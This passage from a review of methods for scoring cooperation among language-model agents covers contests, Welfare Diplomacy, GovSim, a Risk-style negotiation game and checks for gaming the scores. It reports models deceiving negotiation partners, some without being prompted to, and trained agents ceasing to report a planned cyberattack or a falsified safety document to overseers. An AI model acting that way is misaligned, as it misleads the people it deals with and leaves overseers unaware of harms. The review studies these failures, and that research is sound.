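| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Talk doesn't bind anyone |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Friends prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Each wants a better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike | Those who keep working keep earning |
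| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Elders must also satisfy their own villagers |

The contest did not follow the protocol strictly. According to the appendix, the organisers based the final ranking on agents' average returns, not on the share of players who cooperated. A language model assigned the returns based on what had happened in the game. The organisers reasoned that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself, so its own return could stand in for a cooperation score.

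The 2023 Melting Pot contest relied on similar reasoning. There too the condition held only approximately, since according to the appendix defecting "typically" lowered an agent's return. The organisers also deliberately included some chances to profit from partners' irrational behaviour, and some background players who offered no chance to cooperate. In the strike example, when four players strike unconditionally, the agent that goes to work gets both the day's wages and the rise, so its return is the highest.

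The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest return theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well or worse.

After testing all the agents in held-out scenarios, the organisers ran a final in which six agents, including the baseline, played with one another. The same three agents led the final under Elo and under all three voting rules that Smith and colleagues applied. In the held-out scenarios, the agents' ranking had depended much more on the scoring method.

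| Agent | Held-out scenarios: Elo | Held-out scenarios: Ranked Pairs | Final: Elo | Final: voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 8 | **1** | **1** |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | **1 (tied)** | 4 | 5 |
| megamind | **1** | **1 (tied)** | 6 | 4 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

Changing the partners made more difference than changing the scoring rule. Megamind was first or tied for first in the held-out scenarios by both rules in the table, but it finished behind the baseline by Elo in the final. Its code used the history of play to choose a personality that would counter the other players. A likely explanation is that this worked better against the organisers' fairly simple background players than against other contestants' agents.

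Two teams built agents to recognise other agents of the same kind, a method that had worked in Melting Pot. This time, their agents ranked only 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo in the held-out scenarios.

The results are weak evidence about current models. Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards, and it sometimes failed to produce a usable answer. Participants complained that agents' actions did not match what they said. A more capable model might avoid many of these failures without being more inclined to cooperate. The evaluation also had only 14 held-out scenarios, and the reported drop from development scores suggests that some teams had tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios.

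### Persuasion as cooperation and as influence

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they thought it required. Smith and colleagues inferred each agent's abilities with a statistical model that compares its scores with the demands of each scenario. Persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from the baseline, and the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

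Whether persuasion is a form of cooperation depends on what the agent persuades others to do. A worker who talks a hesitant colleague into joining a strike may raise both their wages. Someone who talks three friends into going to a pub that only he likes scores just as well on the share of cooperative acts, because everyone goes to the same place. If he is scored on his own return, he does better than if he had suggested a compromise.

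The organisers had the first kind in mind. They defined persuasion as convincing others through reasoned dialogue "while maintaining cooperative intent". They also didn't tag Haggling, where a better price for one player is worse for the other, as a test of persuasion. Both choices support reading the result as evidence of cooperation.

The other four substrates all had the persuasion tag, so an agent that was good at everything except haggling would look persuasive, even if it succeeded because of a better memory. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about persuasion than it appears.

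The contestants' descriptions of their agents suggest both motives. The team behind taehun_cgcal designed it to find common ground with the other agents while accounting for its own expected profit. Another team described its agent as adversarial and said it manipulated opponents by repeating altered versions of their stated plans. A tester could distinguish the two kinds of influence by comparing what the same partners earn with a persuasive agent and with the baseline.

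### Welfare in place of victory

Scoring outcomes doesn't require a list of cooperative acts, so it suits games where nobody knows the best arrangement beforehand. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) created such a test by changing the scoring of the board game Diplomacy.

In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players compete for supply centres, and a player wins by being the first to hold 18. Mukobi and colleagues object to using it as a test of cooperation because only one player can win, so any alliance works against somebody. Good play therefore requires a lot of deception and betrayal. The players' results also always add up to the same total, so welfare measures are uninformative.

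Their version has no winner. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and every winter each player receives

$$\text{welfare points} = \text{supply centres} - \text{military units}$$

A country with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. If it disbands four of the units, it earns 4 but may be easy for a neighbour to invade. All seven countries can prosper by disarming together, as long as none of them attacks the others.

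Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can be stable in a simplified game with at least six players. Every player takes a nearby unclaimed centre in the first turn and disarms in an agreed year. If a player rearms and seizes territory, the others take that player's centres. Disarming a year earlier is better for everybody but leaves more time for someone to cheat. The plan fails if the agreed year is two years before the last, because a cheat can then seize undefended centres when it's too late for the others to retaliate effectively. High welfare therefore depends on players being able to organise punishment.

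Language models played ten-year games in which the same model controlled all seven countries. The researchers measured welfare by the Nash product, with disagreement values of 0. Most agents disarmed and achieved high welfare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better on this measure than players choosing moves at random. The models also captured fewer centres from each other than under the ordinary rules, which is direct evidence that changing the score changed how the same models played.

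Most of these agents were also highly exploitable. Mukobi and colleagues measured this by replacing one or two players with agents designed to exploit the rest. A group can reach high welfare because none of its members tries to attack, much as two unconditional cooperators do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Welfare among copies of an agent can't show whether they could have defended their cooperation against an attacker, so the researchers report both welfare and exploitability.

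The figures come from 2023 models, with only five runs per condition, so they don't describe current systems. The test design is still useful, but it lacks the community of expert human players that ordinary Diplomacy has, so the scores can't be compared with a human standard.

### Training on the group's result

A fixed list of cooperative acts can fail in games like GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents fish from a shared stock. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five villagers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 each in the first month, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to 50, and taking 10 each in the second month empties the lake. A tester who had labelled a catch of 10 tonnes as cooperative would still score all five villagers as cooperative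 that month.

A developer who cares about outcomes might reward agents for the group's outcome during training and expect cooperation to follow. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained this way. In each task, one copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others to work with it on jobs such as writing software or analysing data. Training used only the total reward, without estimating each agent's contribution.

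Zarov and colleagues then tested versions from different stages of training on games and dilemmas not used in training. Cooperation held up where rules enforced it or it brought a payoff within the episode, but declined where it depended on trust or brought no such payoff. In a public goods game, cooperation recovered late but remained well below its earlier peak.

The clearest decline was in an eight-player version of the Stag Hunt, where hunting hare guarantees 4 tokens and a stag hunt succeeds only if at least six players take part. After only four chose the stag in the first round, the agents reasoned that joining the next hunt was too risky. They didn't describe their choice in selfish terms, and the researchers found that spite towards other groups had fallen, so a tester looking for bad motives would have found little wrong.

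In another scenario, a crew was running out of breathable gas, and some members had to leave so that the rest could survive. The crew drew lots, but nobody was required to follow the result. Late in training, the whole crew died for the first time, in two runs. An agent whose name had been drawn said it was happy to go if the group thought it should, the group left the decision to the agent, and everyone stayed until the gas ran out. A metric based on what agents say would score this agent as willing to make the greatest possible sacrifice.

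Scores based on acts also depend on which acts the tester counts. In simulated emergencies, the agents never took control from human overseers or joined a cyberattack, so a score that counted only harmful acts would have stayed perfect. But the share of runs in which an agent reported the planned attack to the evaluations team fell from 77% early in training to at most 3% from step 150 on. In another scenario, the share of engineers who reported a falsified safety document dropped from 68% to below 40%, recovered fully, and then fell to 53%.

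Zarov and colleagues suggest that training never rewarded agents for telling outsiders about a problem, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the cause. Without a matching model trained to work alone on the same tasks, they can't show that the reward for group success caused the decline. Their results do show that this reward didn't reliably produce cooperation in other settings.

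### Completing a task together

Some failures to cooperate come from a lack of skill, and outcome scores can reveal these too. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on household tasks in a simulated 3D home. Each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms, and might be limited to a few messages or certain partners. Some tasks also gave agents private side-goals, which didn't directly conflict with the shared goal. A run counted as a success if the required physical changes had happened by the end.

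The tasks require theory of mind, which means keeping track of what others know. For example, an agent that sees a bowl on a table may need to realise that its partner in another room hasn't seen it. To rule out tasks that were too hard to carry out, Juneja and colleagues first gave every agent the others' private information and kept only the tasks the agents could then complete.

On the harder set of tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts. When asked directly what a partner knew, the models answered correctly 45.0% of the time on average. The researchers attribute 93% of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as withholding information a partner needed or wasting scarce messages.

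The zeros are less dramatic than they look. Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of its individual attempts on the harder set, so if every task were equally hard, it would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 3,000. The researchers had also generated this set mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so low scores were to be expected.

Comparing answers with actions is more informative. Gemini-Pro answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on the standard set and 63.3% on the harder set, but the share of attempts it completed fell from 39.2% to 6.7%. Scoring only the answers would have suggested that the model coped better with the harder tasks.

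### Winning by deception

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored language-model agents by wins. In their game, based on Risk, four players fight over a map of 12 territories in four regions. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two of the regions, and the first to reach their goal wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation. Players can promise troops or agree not to attack each other, but these deals aren't binding.

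Negotiation matters in this game, since agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3% of the time, against 22.2% for ordinary agents. Forty people also played, against three agents at a time. They won 41.5% of their games, while ordinary agents won 22.0% from the same starting positions. The people bargained harder, closing 73.5% of their negotiations with a deal, compared with 94.0% for the agents, and rarely promising troops.

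O'Neill and colleagues turned these differences into extra instructions for the agents and tested each instruction from 162 starting positions. One instruction was to ask for deals in the agent's own favour, another was to seek troops from others, and a third was to use deception when necessary. To test whether flexible alliances matter, they used a fourth instruction to keep returning to a single partner.

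| Prompt | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | **7.4%** | **77.0%** |
| Ask for more | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Seek troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive | **32.7%** | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The deceivers won the most games and the most honest agents won the fewest. However, the deceivers won only 53 games to the troop-seekers' 50, a difference far too small to show that lying works better. The troop-seekers deceived hardly more than ordinary agents did, so a tester who looked at promises kept as well as wins would choose them. Wins alone would give a developer no reason to do so.

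Even the improvement over ordinary agents is somewhat uncertain. Each of the three successful prompts gave a statistically significant result, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.041, but this is only moderate evidence when several prompts are tested. The deception figures also rely on a language model to judge, from the agents' private reasoning, whether they had misled a partner.

O'Neill and colleagues don't report the partners' results separately. If every game has one winner, though, the other three players' combined share of wins fell from 77.8% to 67.3% when the agent was prompted to deceive, or from about 26% to 22% each on average. The agent also broke 38% of its promises to them instead of 29%. Win rates don't measure whether any of these players would have been better off refusing to negotiate.

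The gain also depends on the other players not doing the same. If all four were prompted to deceive, each would still win 25% of games on average, and everyone would face more lies. If the game were scored by welfare, the group's score would probably fall, but here the total number of wins is fixed.

Breaking promises doesn't seem to be necessary for winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games from the starting positions used in the human study, about as often as people did, and kept 77.7% of its promises, compared with 65.4% for people. But it also deceived partners in 31.2% of its negotiations without being told to. O'Neill and colleagues warn that an apparently harmless game was enough to bring out deception that a model might refuse if asked for it directly.

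The winning prompt also told the agent to "convince other players that actions benefiting you are also in their best interests". In Concordia's strike, a worker could truthfully tell a colleague the same thing about an action that benefits them both. One way to reward only honest persuasion would be to keep the map and the private negotiations but give each player points for territory held in peace, as Mukobi and colleagues did with Diplomacy. The tester could then check whether partners benefited from believing the agent.

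## Checking whether a high score reflects cooperation

A tester can use five checks to find out whether a high score reflects cooperation. The simplest is to look at what the agent's partners earned, to see whether they benefited from it. A tester can also put a baseline agent in the same position, change the partners, try to exploit the agent, and infer which abilities its results depended on. Each check can expose a high score that came from something other than cooperation, but each also misses cases that another would catch.

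### Co-players' returns

This check takes almost no extra work because the game already records every player's returns. After the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the organisers compared these returns with the ranking and found that many leading entries had left their co-players with little. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* also breaks the returns down by game, which matters because an agent can treat its partners well in Clean Up and badly in Territory.

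A score based on the lowest return can depend on whether the tester averages each player's returns over episodes before or after taking the minimum. Suppose two players share a cleaning job, and in each episode the cleaner earns 0 while the other earns 20. In one pair the same player always cleans, while in another the players swap roles after every episode. The lowest return in any single episode is 0 for both pairs, but over many episodes the players average 0 and 20 in the first pair and 10 each in the second.

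*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* averages each agent's returns over many episodes before computing the total, the lowest return and the Nash welfare. In its Escape Room game, it records how often each agent escapes through the door. It counts the job of working the lever, which carries a penalty, as shared only if every agent has a positive return and the agents escape about equally often.

As with the aggressive bot in Territory, low returns among co-players don't always mean that an agent behaved badly. High returns can mislead too, since co-players in a game with plentiful rewards may do well whoever joins them.

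### A baseline in the agent's place

To separate the agent's effect from the scenario's, a tester can run the scenario again with another agent in the same position and compare total welfare:

$$\Delta W = W(\text{agent, partners}) - W(\text{baseline, partners})$$

If the difference is positive, the group did better with the agent than with the baseline.

An agent's measured contribution depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, the group collected 10 fewer apples with the free rider than with a turn-taker, but 40 more than with an empty seat. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines an agent's contribution relative to a reference state for that agent, so a tester must choose the reference state before calculating the contribution. A claim that an agent raised welfare by 40 is therefore incomplete unless it says what the agent was compared with.

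An agent's measured contribution also depends on which other agents are present. Suppose two porters can carry a load worth 10 together but can't move it alone. Removing either one loses all 10, so each appears to have contributed 10, although the total was only 10. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that a single number per agent is enough only when the agents don't interact. When they do interact, a tester has to state an agent's contribution separately for each group it might join.

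The Shapley value averages these contributions over every order in which the group could have assembled, which gives each porter 5. But testers usually have to approximate it, because the number of possible teams grows so fast with group size. The figure of 5 also doesn't show that each porter is useless alone.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) applies the same kind of comparison to single actions. It estimates how much agent $i$'s action changes what agent $j$ can expect to earn:

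$$Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_{j|i}(s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game and $\mathbf{a}$ is everyone's actions. The first term is $j$'s expected return given what $i$ did, and the second is a default that averages over what $i$ might have done. Comparing the two can help a tester find the moment when an agent harmed its partner. However, the default comes from the agent's own usual behaviour, so if an agent steals at every opportunity, the default already includes the theft and each theft appears to have no effect. Using a separate baseline agent to set the default avoids this problem.

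Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Performance*, show that an agent's own results can be a poor measure of its contribution to the team. They simulated a harbour where two fast scouts look for floating plastic and two slower foragers remove it. Only foragers collect plastic, so scoring each agent by the amount it collects would give the scouts zero. Yet removing one scout reduced the total collected by 11% when the agents had trained by reinforcement learning, and by 16% when they took whichever move gave the highest immediate reward. Removing one forager reduced it by less than 4% in both cases.

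All four agents in the harbour have the same goal, so removing one measures only how useful it was. In a mixed-motive game, removing an agent can also show that the group does better without it, even if it is very capable.

### Different partners

An agent may raise welfare with one set of partners and lower it with another. *Melting Pot 2.0* warns that researchers who don't test for this can mistake agents' overfitting to one another for progress.

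For agents that use a recognition signal, a tester could run the same scenario twice, with background players that copy the signal in the second run. If the agents attack their co-players only in the first run, their cooperation depends on membership. The tester has to know the signal, but recordings may reveal it, as they did in the contest. Alternatively, the tester could run matches between different developers' agents, like those in the Concordia final, without knowing the signal.

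Partners can also become less reliable. Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues replaced a growing share of the scouts' moves with random ones and measured how much waste the foragers still collected. They tested the two kinds of team already described and one that searched by random walks. The last row gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the results as the share of random moves rises from zero to 100%.

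| | Learned | Greedy | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste collected with normal scouts | **98.7%** | 98.2% | 80.4% |
| Share of tasks that relied on a scout's discovery | **95%** | 90% | 69% |
| Change in collection as scouts become random | −41 points | −45 points | **−21 points** |

The learned and greedy teams collected almost the same amount of waste, so the usual score did not distinguish them. In the noise test, the learned team's performance declined slowly until about half the scouts' moves were random, whereas the greedy team's declined more steadily.

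A tester who looked only for the smallest loss would choose the random-walk team, which was the worst of the three. It lost the least because it had less to lose and because its foragers searched for themselves when they knew of no waste to collect. The slope therefore measures how much one team depends on the other as well as how robust their cooperation is.

The study also measured how evenly the foragers divided the work, but an even split isn't evidence that they were trying to be fair. Both the learned and the greedy foragers ended up with fairly even shares, although the greedy ones took no account of their teammates. Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues attribute this to scouts finding waste faster than one forager could reach it.

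### Exploitability

An agent that lets its partners exploit it can pass all these checks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates leaves its partners well off and raises the total payoff compared with a defector, whatever the partner does. To find out how much a partner could take from an agent, a tester can train a new partner against it and reward that partner only for its own return.

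With the usual payoffs and ten rounds, an ideal exploiter would get these results:

| Agent under test | Most a partner can earn | What the agent then earns | Total for two copies of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 0 | **60** |
| Tit for Tat | 32 | **27** | **60** |
| Always defects | **10** | 10 | 20 |

The constant defector is the hardest to exploit, but two constant defectors earn only 20 between them. Low exploitability therefore counts in an agent's favour only if the agent also scores well on welfare.

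The best reply to Tit for Tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth and last, which earns 2 more than cooperating throughout. A tester who used only unconditional defectors would miss this weakness, because those defectors earn only 14 against Tit for Tat. Trivedi and colleagues wanted contest agents that antisocial players couldn't easily exploit, and their test scenarios included defectors, free riders and aggressors. But the organisers had prepared these bots in advance, so none had learned the weaknesses of a particular entry.

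A trained exploiter also gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. If it finds a way to take 20 points, a better exploiter might take more, and even if it finds nothing, a better one might succeed.

### Measurement layouts

The checks so far compare what different players earn. An ability profile instead breaks down one agent's results by what each test required. In *Beyond the high score*, Marko Tešić and four colleagues inferred such profiles for entries in the Melting Pot contest. All five also co-wrote the contest report.

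They used a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers an agent's abilities from its scores and from the demands of each test. In general, both abilities and demands can come in degrees, with success more likely the further an ability exceeds the demand. In this version, a demand is either present or absent. The expected score on test $i$ is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big]$$

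where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if test $i$ makes demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each demand contributes one factor to the product. If the demand is present, the factor is the agent's ability to meet it, $\theta_j$. If it is absent, the factor is a base rate, $\rho$, which is the same for all demands. Because the factors multiply, a strong ability can't make up for a missing one.

The researchers knew the scores and the demands, so they used the formula in reverse to estimate $\theta_j$ and $\rho$. They began by assuming that all ability values between 0 and 1 were equally likely and that base rates were probably high. They then worked out which combinations of values would make the observed scores probable. This gave them a best estimate for each ability, with a range around it.

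In an invented test with two possible demands, reciprocity and convention following, agent X has a base rate of 0.95 and abilities of 0.4 and 0.5. Agent Y has 0.8 for all three.

| Demands present | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | **0.90** | 0.64 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.38 | **0.64** |
| Convention following only | 0.48 | **0.64** |
| Both | 0.20 | **0.64** |

X's 0.90 is 0.95 times 0.95, and its 0.20 is 0.4 times 0.5. Suppose every test includes either both demands or neither. If 80% of the tests include neither, X leads by 0.76 to 0.64. If half include neither, Y leads by 0.64 to 0.55. X and Y tie when about 63% of the tests include neither demand.

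The averages depend as much on the mix of tests as on the agents. X and Y have the same profiles under both mixes, and a tester who knows those profiles can calculate how the agents would rank under another mix.

### Profiles of the contest entries

For the real entries, Tešić and his co-authors had scores from all 51 final scenarios and a list of the cooperative demands of each scenario. They averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries, and fitted a separate model to each entry.

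Entries with higher contest scores had higher base rates. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and convention following, and some at a demand labelled "prosocial newcomers". The entries didn't differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The researchers think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. Several entries trained by reinforcement learning also had high base rates, so this explanation may apply to them as well as to the winner's hand-written rules.

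The table compares an entry from the top-scoring team with one from a lower-ranked team. The expected scores follow from the researchers' estimates and formula, with each entry's results rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Top-scoring team's entry | Lower-ranked team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | **0.84** | 0.81 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | **0.82** |
| Convention following | 0.57 | **0.70** |
| Playing as a visitor | **0.97** | 0.51 |
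| Expected score with no demands | **0.29** | 0.23 |
| Expected score with reciprocity only | 0.14 | **0.23** |
| Expected score as a visitor only | **0.33** | 0.14 |
| Expected score with both | **0.17** | 0.15 |

In a scenario that makes none of the model's seven demands, the expected score is the base rate raised to the seventh power, so a small difference in base rates produces a larger difference in expected scores. A base rate of 0.84, for example, gives an expected score of about 0.29. The top team's entry has only a slightly higher base rate than the lower-ranked entry, but its expected score is about a quarter higher. If an entry's ability to meet a demand equals its base rate, adding that demand doesn't change its expected score. A demand for reciprocity makes little difference to the lower-ranked entry's expected score but halves that of the top team's entry.

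The uncertainty ranges for reciprocity are far apart (0.38 to 0.45 and 0.74 to 0.91), while those for convention following nearly overlap. The top-scoring team's entry was also strong enough as a visitor to come out slightly ahead even when visiting players with whom reciprocity mattered.

### How far to trust the profiles

The uneven abilities are better evidence that the ranking missed something than the higher base rates are. Most demands appeared in few scenarios, so the base rate made up most of the seven factors in a typical score. An entry that scored well overall would therefore almost inevitably get a high base rate, whether or not its designers had targeted scenarios without demands. It may also have been more competent at the games.

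The choice of demands is another weakness. The contest organisers had tagged the scenarios with 16 demands, but three of these applied to exactly the same scenarios as others. Of the remaining 13, the researchers kept the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a test harder.

But the researchers chose the demands using the entries' scores. If the strongest entries had all been good at some form of cooperation, scores might not have fallen where it was needed, and the model would have left it out. The tags for defence and flexibility were among those left out. The researchers acknowledge that demands associated with higher scores might also represent important abilities, but they consider the data too sparse to study them.

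The duplicates also make some labels uncertain. The teaching demand appeared in exactly the same scenarios as sanctioning, so an entry rated high on teaching might actually have been good at sanctioning. Time pressure also can't be separated from partner choice or ostracism. As with persuasion in the Concordia profiles of Smith and colleagues, an ability's name depends on which tag it happens to have.

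The model predicted several entries poorly, so the researchers compared profiles only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. For most entries, it did better than predicting the average, but two less interpretable methods did slightly better. An earlier layout of the model for eight entries, described in the contest appendix, had a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for using each entry's average and 0.012 for a method called XGBoost. But XGBoost doesn't produce a profile, so it couldn't have shown which entries struggled with reciprocity.

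Even the model's good predictions may be weak evidence that it can predict results in new scenarios. To test the model, the researchers set aside a fifth of each entry's results. For most entries, this left 653 results for fitting, which isn't a multiple of 16, so they must have split at least one scenario's results between fitting and testing. The test therefore probably used further episodes of scenarios already included in the fitting. Setting aside whole scenarios would be a harder test and closer to what a developer needs to know.

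The model also did not account for which game each scenario came from. The earlier layout did, and in it the top team's entry was rated worst of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma but very good as a visitor and at defence. The entry's low reciprocity in the later analysis could be partly due to that one game.

Finally, the profiles use only the focal agents' returns. A high "reciprocity" estimate means that an agent earned a lot in scenarios tagged as requiring reciprocity, so an agent that exploited its partners in those scenarios would also get a high estimate. A profile can show where an agent's score came from, but a tester needs the co-players' returns to know whether the co-players benefited.

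### Weights, thresholds and hidden measures

An obvious objection to using several measures of welfare, as Trivedi and colleagues recommended, is that a contest needs a winner, so somebody still has to weight the measures. Suppose the score is

$$\bar R + \lambda \bar B$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return of the focal agents, $\bar B$ is that of the background agents and $\lambda$ is the weight on the latter. In the land-sharing example, sharing earns everybody 5, while the attackers get 7 each and their victim gets 0. Sharing wins only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. If the attackers got 8 each, it would have to be above 0.6.

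Developers can also target several measures, just as they can target one. If they know which scenarios carry the reciprocity tag, they can write special rules for them. Some of this targeting would be harmless, since an agent that raises its co-players' returns to win has still raised them. But a developer could also build an agent that helps co-players just enough to score well on the published measures while harming them in ways that go unmeasured.

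A tester could avoid some of the weighting by ranking agents by their own returns and disqualifying any whose co-players average less than a set minimum. A minimum of 4 would disqualify the attackers in the example, but a cleverer pair might leave the third player exactly 4 and keep 5.4 each, for a total of 14.8 instead of 15. The minimum doesn't eliminate the harm, but it limits how much of it an agent can get credit for. Someone has to choose the minimum, and what co-players earn alongside a baseline agent is a reasonable starting point.

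Another response is to keep some measures secret from developers. The contest hid scenarios, but everyone knew that only focal returns counted. Policies built around that fact also did well in the hidden scenarios, so hiding scenarios wasn't enough to keep developers from designing for the measure.

The co-players' returns worked somewhat like a withheld measure, because the organisers examined them only afterwards. They provide some evidence that a withheld measure can detect gaming, but not that it would deter it, since no team expected to be judged that way. Withholding a measure also has drawbacks. Developers can't use it to improve their agents until the results are public, and after that they can train for it in the next contest.

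Neither the contest report nor *Beyond the high score* tested thresholds or withheld measures experimentally. The organisers recommended using several welfare measures based on their judgement in hindsight, without rerunning the contest under different rules. To test a threshold directly, researchers could randomly assign teams to one of two leaderboards, one based only on the agents' own returns and the other with a threshold for co-players' returns. They would then score all the entries on a measure that neither group had seen. If the threshold improves behaviour generally, the second group's agents should do better on that measure too. If they do better only on co-players' returns, the teams have only learned to meet the threshold.
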